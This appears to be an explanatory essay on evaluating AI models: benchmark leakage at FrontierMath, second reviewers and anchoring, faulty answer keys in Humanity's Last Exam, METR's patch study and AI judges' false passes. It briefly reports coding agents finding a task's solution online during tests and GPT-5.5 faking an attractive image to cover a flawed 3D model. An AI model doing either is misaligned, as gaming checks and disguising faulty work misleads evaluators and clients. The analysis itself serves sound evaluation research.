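Tasks that are already public are harder to protect. OpenAI suggests putting them behind a password or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and filter it out of their training data. The canary string only works if every developer does the filtering.

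In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems for a test called First Proof. The solutions had never been published and were kept encrypted for a week, so AI models couldn't recall them from training, but they could still get human help. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI's models worked alongside human experts, although the rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI believed that at least six of its solutions were probably correct, but a grader couldn't tell from a proof whether its ideas came from the AI or a person.

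Tasks that date from after a model's training don't need to be secret, but this protection doesn't last long. Owen and Bye's task lost it within a single project. The organisers also have to block web access, because some of the coding agents in METR's tests found the programmer's solution online. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* avoids leaked answers altogether by using problems that no one had solved when it was published. This works only if a program can recognise a correct solution, so it doesn't help with market reports.

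Access records can make the response to a leak much less drastic. After the OpenReview bug, the site's server logs showed that the bug had barely affected ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles papers on language technology. Nearly all its reviews were already final, and *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that only a few late ones could have been influenced.

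Organisers can also keep records of graders' chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that blocking copy and paste reduces undisclosed chatbot use among paid online workers but doesn't end it. Some of the ICML reviewers proposed that conferences provide a vetted chatbot that logs every request. That would keep confidential papers inside one system, though a reviewer could still open another chatbot on their phone.

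### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while most rivals solved about 2%. On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

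Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying.

Critics objected to OpenAI's access to FrontierMath in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and in the comments below it. Epoch had told contributors to keep the problems strictly confidential, while OpenAI, whose models the test would measure, had most of the answers. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and one contributor asked how anyone could check. Others argued that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, because a company that can run the test whenever it likes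 can try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in the same discussion for the secrecy but defended the benchmark. He said that AI companies benefit from a clean test of their own models, and that OpenAI's staff had publicly described FrontierMath as strongly held out, meaning kept apart from training. OpenAI had also supported the plan to withhold some solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that o3's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

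TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's test in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own is little evidence of leakage, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, and remembered answers would have raised both scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests other reasons for such gaps, including differences in computing power, in the software around the model and in the set of problems.

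The withheld solutions allow a better test. If OpenAI's models benefit from leaked answers, they should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, separately for the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the hardest problems (Tier 4):

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | 52% of 237 | 25% of 28 |
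| Solved, where Epoch withheld it | 42% of 53 | 55% of 20 |

The two comparisons point in opposite directions, and neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on withheld problems. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

These results are some evidence against a large leak, but they can't rule out a moderate one. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points. Even if Epoch had withheld half of the 290 solutions, the margin of error would be about 11 points. OpenAI also had the questions for all Tier 1–3 problems, and a company in that position could hire mathematicians to solve the ones whose solutions were withheld. Tier 4 is the only tier where Epoch withheld the questions as well.

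The withheld problems may also be harder or easier than the others. Epoch could check this with models from companies that have no access to FrontierMath. If those models also did 10 points worse on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would reflect difficulty rather than a leak.

Keeping the problems private may also have allowed errors to survive. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Mathematicians might have found many of these errors sooner if the problems had been public, but the companies that train the models could then have read the problems too. The scores for GPT-5.4 Pro come from the uncorrected version.

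## Second reviewers and the settling of disagreements

A careful second reading might have caught many of the errors in FrontierMath's hardest tier before the problems were used. Evaluators often promise a "second review", but they use the term for three practices that guard against different mistakes.

### Independent scores, checks and adjudication

In an independent second score, Lind reads report 17 without knowing that Okafor gave it a 7. In a check, Lind sees the 7, and perhaps Okafor's reasons, and decides whether to change it. If two scores disagree, they go to adjudication, where a third expert, Sato, decides the final score or the firm applies a rule, such as taking the lower of the two.

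The firm can measure how well its graders agree only if they score independently. Each independent score requires a full reading, so many evaluators instead have a second reviewer check the first grader's score, which is quicker and good at catching careless slips. Adjudication produces the single verdict needed to calculate a pass rate, but it usually doesn't cover reports on which both graders made the same mistake.

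*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined all three in an audit of six sets of physics questions on which AI models had scored surprisingly badly. For four of the sets, doctoral students in physics examined 250 questions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They decided whether the fault lay in the question or its reference answer, in the automatic marking, or in the model's physics. Two students labelled most of the questions separately, but each could see a preliminary review written by an AI. When they disagreed, a third review settled the label.

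### Anchoring on the first score

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found the same effect in experts. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 chose about five.

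Neither experiment involved a second grader, and Okafor's score is a better guide to report 17 than a pair of dice, so Lind may be right to give it some weight. The problem is that the firm treats Lind's score as an independent second opinion. Suppose Lind would have given a 4 but, after seeing the 7, moves halfway towards it and gives a 5.5. If Lind does this with every report, the average of the two scores is three-quarters Okafor's opinion and one-quarter Lind's.

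This raises the agreement between the graders but makes their average score less accurate. With the variances used earlier (4 for the reports' quality and 4 for each grader's total error), two independent graders' scores correlate at 0.50, and their average is typically off by 1.4 points. If Lind moves halfway towards each of Okafor's scores, the correlation rises to 0.87, but the average is typically off by 1.6 points.

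Two graders can also anchor on the same third opinion. The students in the physics audit worked separately, but both had read the AI's preliminary review of the question, so some of their agreement may have come from that. Ansari and colleagues took more care with the other two question sets by asking each reviewer to outline an approach to the problem before reading the reference solution.

The firm could measure anchoring among its own graders. It would show Lind a first score for each report, raised by one point for a random half of the reports and lowered by one point for the rest. If Lind's scores then average half a point higher for the raised half, Lind moves about a quarter of the way towards the score shown. The firm would have to discard Lind's scores from the test afterwards and tell Lind why. A simpler precaution is to record Lind's own score before revealing Okafor's, and to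 keep both the original and any revision.

### Agreement before adjudication

In the physics audit, two students labelled 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 140 of them (71.4%). Kappa was roughly 0.46 if they used the three labels in about the same proportions as the final results. The third review then settled the other 56 questions. This left every question with one label, so readers can't tell from the final labels alone how often the students disagreed.

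Comparing each student's labels with the final labels would overstate how often the two students agreed. If the third review always sided with one of them, then on average a student's label matched the final one on 168 of the 196 questions, or 85.7%. That is 14 points too high, because the winner of every dispute is counted as having agreed with the outcome. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement from the original scores. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report agreement in a suitable form in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, their study of AI-run social science. Three experts judged each piece of research independently, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.67.

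In the original labels, 22 of the 56 disputes over physics questions had one student blaming the model and the other blaming the question or the marking. Only 12 of all 250 questions were finally classed as the model's mistakes, so the third review must have cleared the model in at least ten of those 22 disputes. If it had blamed the model in all 22, the total would have been between 22 and 34. Even then, at least 86% of the failures would not have been the model's fault, so the audit's main conclusion would still hold.

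A rule for settling disagreements can affect the results as much as the person who settles them. Suppose three experts each wrongly find a critical failure in 10% of sound studies, and their errors are unrelated. Then 27% of sound studies fail if one vote is enough to fail a study, but only 2.8% fail if two votes are needed. Zhu and colleagues found critical failures in 72% of the studies that an AI ran without supervision and in 16% of those that used fixed code for the statistics and required human approval at three points. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain under a different rule, but either percentage could change considerably.

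### Rechecking only the failures

People usually ask for a second review when a result surprises them, and a strong model's failure is more surprising than its success. Developers also have reason to appeal against a failing mark but not a passing one. This makes the review one-sided, because second reviewers recheck only the failures.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Each grader mismarks 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Okafor passes 54 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, so the AI's score is 58. Lind then rechecks the 42 answers that Okafor failed, without seeing Okafor's reasons. Six of these are right, and Lind passes 5.4 of them on average. The other 36 are wrong, and Lind passes 3.6 of those by mistake. The score rises by nine, to 67.

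| Procedure | Right answers passed (of 60) | Wrong answers passed (of 40) | Score | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 54 | 4 | 58 | 0 |
| Recheck the failures | 59.4 | 7.6 | 67 | 42 |
| Recheck the passes | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 | 58 |
| Majority of three graders | 58.3 | 1.1 | 59.4 | 200 |

Lind and Okafor are equally lenient here. If Lind marked all 100 answers independently, they would disagree on 18, and each would pass nine answers that the other failed. Rechecking only Okafor's failures would therefore find just the nine disagreements that raise the AI's score, while rechecking only Okafor's passes would find just the nine that lower it.

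One-sided review is easy to defend because it improves the individual marks. Okafor alone gives ten answers the wrong mark, and the recheck reduces that number to 8.2. But Okafor's ten errors mostly cancelled out in the total, while nearly all of the remaining 8.2 raise it. More rounds make the total less accurate. If each answer gets up to five readings and needs only one passing mark, the expected score is about 76.

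Reading everything three times is expensive, but a third grader is needed only when the first two disagree. Limiting third readings to those cases cuts the extra readings from 200 to 118 and gives the same result, provided the third grader doesn't know how the others voted. A firm that can afford only 50 rechecks could recheck a random half of the failures and a random half of the passes. It would expect to overturn 4.5 marks in each direction, which would show that the original score of 58 needed little correction.

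### When graders share a mistake

These calculations assume that graders make unrelated errors. At the other extreme, every grader fails the same six right answers and passes the same four wrong ones. The graders then agree perfectly, and the score is 58 whether it comes from one reading, a recheck or a vote of three.

Even careful graders can share errors if their answer key is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the key is wrong for six of those 60, and each grader independently departs from the key on 10% of answers. The average score would be 53.2 with one grader and 53.8 with a majority vote of three. With more graders, the majority score would approach 54, which is still six points too low. Any two graders would agree on 82% of answers, the same rate as with a perfect key.

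Rechecking only the failures would give 62.2, which is closer to the truth than a majority vote only because the upward error from the one-sided review happens to partly offset the downward error from the key. To find the faulty answers in the key, somebody has to solve the questions again without it, or at least treat the key as one more answer that could be wrong.

### Wrong answers in the key: TheoPhysEval

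In October 2026, physicists found such errors in their own test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The organisers converted the answers into numbers to compare them with the specialists' solutions without an AI judge.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but the organisers reviewed those problems with the specialists who had supplied them and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answer to each of those problems was right.

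The organisers describe reviewing answers that didn't match the specialists', but they don't mention reviewing those that did. This one-sided review is far less dangerous than Lind's. Lind could pass a wrong answer through inattention, whereas Astra could gain an undeserved point only by giving the same wrong number as an expert, which hardly ever happens by chance when the answer has several digits.

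An expert and a model could agree on a wrong answer if both made the same mistake. They might, for example, rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper. Chandra and colleagues also disclose that some of the specialists used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a few solutions may contain an AI's errors. One problem asks for the number of independent structures in an expression rather than a long decimal, and two people can easily miscount in the same way.

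The results for Claude Opus 5.5 provide a partial check on the reference answers. Opus failed three of the problems that Astra solved. It gave no valid answer to one, and in the other two the organisers identified a specific mistake, such as using starting values from a related paper instead of the ones in the problem. The organisers therefore had a reason to trust the reference where the two models' answers conflicted. Both models matched the specialist on the other 46 problems, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since they learned from much the same literature.

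Astra's 98% is therefore probably close to the truth. To test it further, the organisers could have new specialists solve ten of the 49 problems without seeing any earlier answer. Even if all ten answers matched the references, the 95% upper confidence limit would be 11 wrong references out of 49, so it would be worth rechecking more than ten.

### Dropping the questions that a model failed

The audit by Ansari and colleagues was also one-sided, on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 250 questions and passed 252 in the four question sets audited, and the students reviewed only the failures. They attributed 143 to flawed questions or reference answers and 95 to faulty marking. In one case, the automatic marking gave no credit for an answer that was algebraically identical to the reference answer.

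The auditors then removed the flawed questions, which can raise a score even if no mark changes. One of the four sets was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 104 of its 202 text-only questions, or 51%, with up to five attempts at each. The students judged 86 of the 98 failed questions to be flawed. Removing those leaves 116 questions, so the same 104 passes now give a score of 90%. In fresh runs that counted every attempt, the model averaged 47.3% on the full set and 78.7% on the reduced one.

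Dropping a flawed question is fair, but the model may also have passed some flawed questions, perhaps by guessing what the author meant or by making the author's mistake, and those questions were kept. If 20 of the 104 passes were wrong answers that matched a wrong reference, for example, the correct pass rate would be about 72% instead of 90%.

The other two sets in the audit are better evidence, because experts reviewed their questions whether or not a model had passed them. They examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of solids and liquids, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Scores can therefore rise sharply even when experts don't review only the failures. Only one expert reviewed each problem, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed with a repair. Adding a missing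 assumption could also make a problem easier, although the auditors tried to avoid that.

### From GPQA to Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA, an older test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows how often a second expert arrives at the answer in the key. It contains several hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in each field answered the questions without seeing the key, and they chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question.

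The validators then read the author's explanation, and some admitted to a clear mistake. Leaving out those mistakes raises their accuracy from 65% to 74%. The higher figure is less independent, because the validators identified their mistakes after seeing the correct answer. It is also one-sided, because it leaves out mistakes but not lucky guesses. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If validators who didn't know the answer guessed at random, they answered only about 53% of the questions correctly from knowledge and another 12% by luck.

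Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, has 2,500 public questions on over a hundred subjects. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe how they chose the questions. Question writers competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question could go forward only if leading AI models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

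A question with a wrong answer in its key will almost always pass a filter that keeps only the questions models fail, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 5% had wrong keys. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would be among the 13,000 that passed, so the share with wrong keys would rise from 5% to about 27% before anyone reviewed them.

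Human review was supposed to remove faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. A reviewer can notice an ambiguous sentence in that time, but can't redo a calculation that every leading model had got wrong.

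*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in the exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, carried out the audit in July 2025 using one of its own agents and outside experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had some interest in showing what its agent could do, but its audit avoided the flaw of checking only questions that a model had failed.

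Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, responded with its own expert review of a similar set of questions and found an error rate of 18%. The revised preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports that the rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as disputed. That is close to FutureHouse's result, so much of the apparent conflict between the two audits may come from the rule for settling disagreements.

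If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, and with 29% wrong it would score about 71%. A model that scored higher must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, which could be a sign of leakage.

Several groups have since corrected parts of the exam. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had survived its audit. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, revised the exam more systematically, and models scored substantially higher on the corrected questions. The 86 flawed physics questions came to light only in September 2026. They make up 43% of the text-only physics questions, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the ones that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Since several versions of the exam are now in use, an HLE score means little unless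 the developer says which version it comes from.

### How the Active Site trial scored its participants

Some evaluations can avoid most of these problems by measuring the result with an instrument. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language models of the time (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked on five tasks over eight weeks, and the main result was the share who completed the three core tasks.

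Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The participants obviously knew which group they were in, but the organisers hid this from nearly everyone who handled the results:

| Step | Who did it | Did they know the participant's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting samples | Two coordinators with no other part in the scoring | Yes |
| Measuring samples against set pass marks | Study staff, using laboratory instruments | No |
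| Verifying results that participants had worked out themselves | Study staff | No |
| Deciding who had followed the study's rules | A committee of three | No |
| Writing the analysis plan and code | Statistician and analysts | No |

The two groups worked in separate rooms, so the organisers used couriers, because anyone who collected a sample in person would have known its group. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code and went by an invented name, such as "Wise Wolf", during the study. The staff also mixed samples from both groups before measuring them, so that the order of arrival would not reveal which group a sample came from.

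The trial used pass criteria instead of a panel of experts. Instruments measured properties such as the share of living cells in a sample, and the sample passed if its measurements met the criteria. For two of the tasks, participants also submitted their own reading of the data, which the staff then verified. The staff could see the participants' reading when they checked it, but they could also compare it with instrument data, so anchoring was less of a risk than in scoring an essay.

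After the trial ended, the organisers cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original value because they had concluded that the supplies they provided made the original too hard to reach. They made the change before learning which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new pass mark to favour one side.

The "independent adjudication" mentioned in the paper's introduction was done by a three-member committee, which used attendance logs and completion times to decide who had taken part fully enough for a secondary analysis. It did not settle disputes about the tasks, and the methods describe no second grader for them. The acknowledgements list one committee member among those who helped with the study's design and operations, so "independent" shouldn't be read as having no connection to the study.

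The committee's decisions affected whether one result was statistically significant. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with language models completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people whom the committee counted as having taken part fully, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). The committee had little room for favouritism, since the main requirement was to attend at least 35 of 39 sessions. But people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so the comparison of all participants is safer.

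A second grader would have made little difference to the main result. If the staff had wrongly failed two people in the language-model group, correcting this would raise its completion rate from 5.2% to 7.8%, above the other group's 6.6%. But with only nine successes in all, the trial couldn't show which group did better in either case. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Narrowing the interval would take more participants or easier tasks.

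## Checking scores with tests, instruments and AI judges

The laboratory instruments in the Active Site trial measured each sample the same way regardless of who had prepared it. Other automated checks are also unaffected by the author's name or by fatigue, but what a pass shows depends on the kind of check.

### What each kind of check establishes

A proof checker is a program that verifies a mathematical proof step by step, once someone has translated it into a formal language. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It catches gaps that a human grader can easily overlook in a long proof. But it checks the formal statement, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. Suppose a theorem concerns "stable" networks, and the formal definition of "stable" contains two conditions that no network can meet at once. Any claim about all stable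 networks is then trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. A person still has to read the definitions and decide whether the result is new or interesting.

A physical measurement shows a fact about an object, within the instrument's margin of error. It can disprove a claim that a grader would have believed from a fluent write-up, such as a claim that the cells in a sample survived. It doesn't show who did the work or whether they could repeat it, and a person has to choose the pass mark. For the consulting firm, the nearest equivalent is to wait a year and compare the forecasts in the reports with what happened.

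A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It catches bugs that a grader reading the code would miss, but it covers only those inputs and doesn't check other qualities of the code. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks, and its code passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that a project could use without changes. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

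A pass from an AI judge proves the least, because it shows only that one model, given one set of instructions, approved the work. But AI judges can score almost anything and can be very thorough. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, researchers gave 15 language models medical papers with errors planted in their methods. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while 607 human reviewers had found 27% in a 2008 experiment with the same papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection.

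A high catch rate is also less useful if the judge reports many errors that aren't there. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the website of an AI reviewing tool, compares the precision (the share of criticisms that count as valid) of its own tool with that of two rivals. Its own tool scores 95.5%, and both rivals score below 60%.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Human error it catches | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
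| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Missed gaps in the logic | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Physical measurement | A property of the object | Belief in a plausible description | Who did the work, and whether it would succeed again |
| Software test | Correct outputs for the chosen inputs | Bugs that appear only when the code runs | Readability, documentation and untested inputs |
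| AI judge | One model approved the work | Fatigue and skipped pages | Faults that the model can't detect |

The stronger checks apply to fewer kinds of work. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason a high score may not predict good performance in a real job.

### METR's patch study

In March 2026, METR measured how far test results overstate the share of AI-written code that a project would accept. It used SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that some models had partly seen in training. Four blinded maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects accepted or sent back 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Most of the patches had already passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

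Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so a low acceptance rate alone wouldn't show that the AI's patches were bad. METR therefore included as controls 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average control as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the rejections seem to have been over details.

METR used the controls to adjust the results:

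adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of controls accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every control passed the tests. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58%, and an acceptance rate of about 23% before the adjustment and about 33% after it.

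METR's margin of error for the 24-point gap leaves out the uncertainty in the controls' 68% acceptance rate. With only 47 controls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The gap could then be from about 16 to 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which might not be true if they could tell the two apart. METR concedes that the maintainers may have been able to tell. The human patches were already part of the maintainers' own projects, and AI code often has typical mistakes and habits of style. METR had also told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones, or that the projects had already merged them.

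If the maintainers recognised some controls and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjustment is too small. If they recognised AI patches and judged them more harshly, the AI's acceptance rate is too low. Either error would make the real gap smaller than 24 points. The real gap would be larger if the maintainers were lenient towards AI code or accepted some bad patches by mistake.

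The study also had too few maintainers to tell strict reviewing apart from poor patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so its large gap may reflect that person's standards. Seeing the same problem several times seems to have had little effect, since acceptance rates barely changed between rounds of review.

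METR's decision to count every patch that failed the tests as a rejection is harder to defend. To check it, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly failed a valid patch for one problem. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark also found many tests that could reject valid code. If the tests wrongly failed more patches than METR assumed, maintainers would have accepted some of them, and the gap would be smaller.

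The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the controls, but this doesn't show that people write better code than AI. Each AI patch was a single attempt, whereas the controls were the final versions that the projects had merged, and human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The comparison is therefore partly between first drafts and finished work. METR expects that better instructions or a round of feedback would fix many of the AI's faults. The study favoured the AI in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

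A fairer study would let the agents respond to the maintainers' comments, then compare how long agents and people take to produce an accepted patch. Newer models might also do better, since the latest one in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### The Remote Labor Index judge

No software test can determine whether a client would accept an animation or a floor plan. Even detailed rubrics worked badly for the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that work could technically meet its rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They had human graders give an overall verdict instead, which takes additional time and money for each new agent.

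The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects in 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent in the original results. Part of the rise may come from better resources, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision.

The 16.1% that news outlets first reported for Fable 5 covered fewer projects because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The later figure equals 38 passes out of 240, so graders have probably scored the other 22 since then.

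To reduce the cost, the organisers built an AI judge that opens the agent's files and the freelancer's, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. Human graders had passed 3.3% of the work by four older agents. The organisers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about the same share, then applied it to two newer models:

| | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
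| Four older agents together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the human graders did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. Its ranking of the models still correlated well with the human ranking (Spearman 0.90). Much of that correlation probably comes from telling the new models from the old ones. The judge separated GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8 by only two projects out of 240, so it could easily have put them in the wrong order.

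### Correcting for false passes and false fails

An organiser who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its pass rate. Treat the human verdict as the truth, and write:

- q for the share of work that is good
- s for the share of good work that the judge passes
- f for the share of bad work that the judge passes, its false-pass rate

The judge's pass rate p is the good work it passes plus the bad work it passes:

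p = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (p − f) / (s − f)

METR's adjustment is this formula with f set to zero and s set to 68%, using maintainers in place of an AI judge.

Matching the judge's pass rate to the human one on the older agents doesn't determine s or f. It only makes the number of false passes equal the number of false fails. To go further, assume that the judge passes 80% of good work and that its tuned pass rate was exactly 3.3%. The first equation then gives the false-pass rate for the older agents:

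f = (0.033 − 0.8 × 0.033) / 0.967 = 0.7%

For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives:

f = (0.179 − 0.8 × 0.0625) / 0.9375 = 14%

For Opus 4.8 it gives 13%. The judge would have passed 12 of GPT-5.5's 15 good projects and 31 of its 225 bad ones.

If the organisers had only the judge's figure of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and corrected it with the error rates from the older agents, they would get (0.179 − 0.007) / (0.8 − 0.007), or about 22%. That is even further from the human figure of 6.25%, because those error rates imply that nearly every pass was genuine and that the judge also missed some good work.

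The 80% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The judge's false-pass rate would have risen from 0% to 12% if it had passed all good work, and from 1.7% to 16% if it had passed only half.

A judge's false-pass rate also depends on the work it grades. Many of the early agents' failures were corrupted or incomplete files, which are easy to reject. Newer agents more often deliver work that looks finished. For an architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a bathroom to go with a flawed 3D model. The Center for AI Safety says finding such faults requires operating professional software competently, which is one of the things AI agents still do worst. The AI critic may also have made the judge's task harder, because if agents revised their work until the critic passed it, the remaining faults would tend to be ones that AI models overlook.

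The judge's mistakes raised both new models' scores by about 11 points, so their ranking did not change. A ranking of two agents could change if one's faults were obvious and the other's were hidden.

### How close AI judges come to experts

GDPval's automated grader, an AI judge based on GPT-5, compares two pieces of work, as the human experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues measured its agreement with an expert at 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts on the same measure. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including those that required internet access or code in a language the judge couldn't run.

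The judge is probably further behind the experts than the five-point gap suggests, because 70.8% isn't the highest agreement a judge could reach. If every comparison had a right answer, ties never occurred and graders' mistakes were unrelated, two experts who were each right 82% of the time would agree on about 71% of comparisons. A judge that was always right would then agree with either expert 82% of the time, and one with 65.7% agreement would be right about 74% of the time. Real comparisons don't fully meet these assumptions. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the judge a full substitute for experts.

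In a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of instructing AI judges on four sets of work that experts had already scored. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one request, was usually the most accurate. More elaborate methods had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted parts, or search for better instructions using invented examples. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a rewritten rubric raised the average error on one set from 10% of the scale to 44%.

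The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores with the simple method were from the experts' score on average, as a share of the scale. The last column shows a weaker model that Dev and colleagues used for comparison.

| Work | GPT-4.1 | Non-expert people | Weaker AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | Not tested | 34.6% |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 18.7% | Not tested |
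| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | Not tested | 12.9% |

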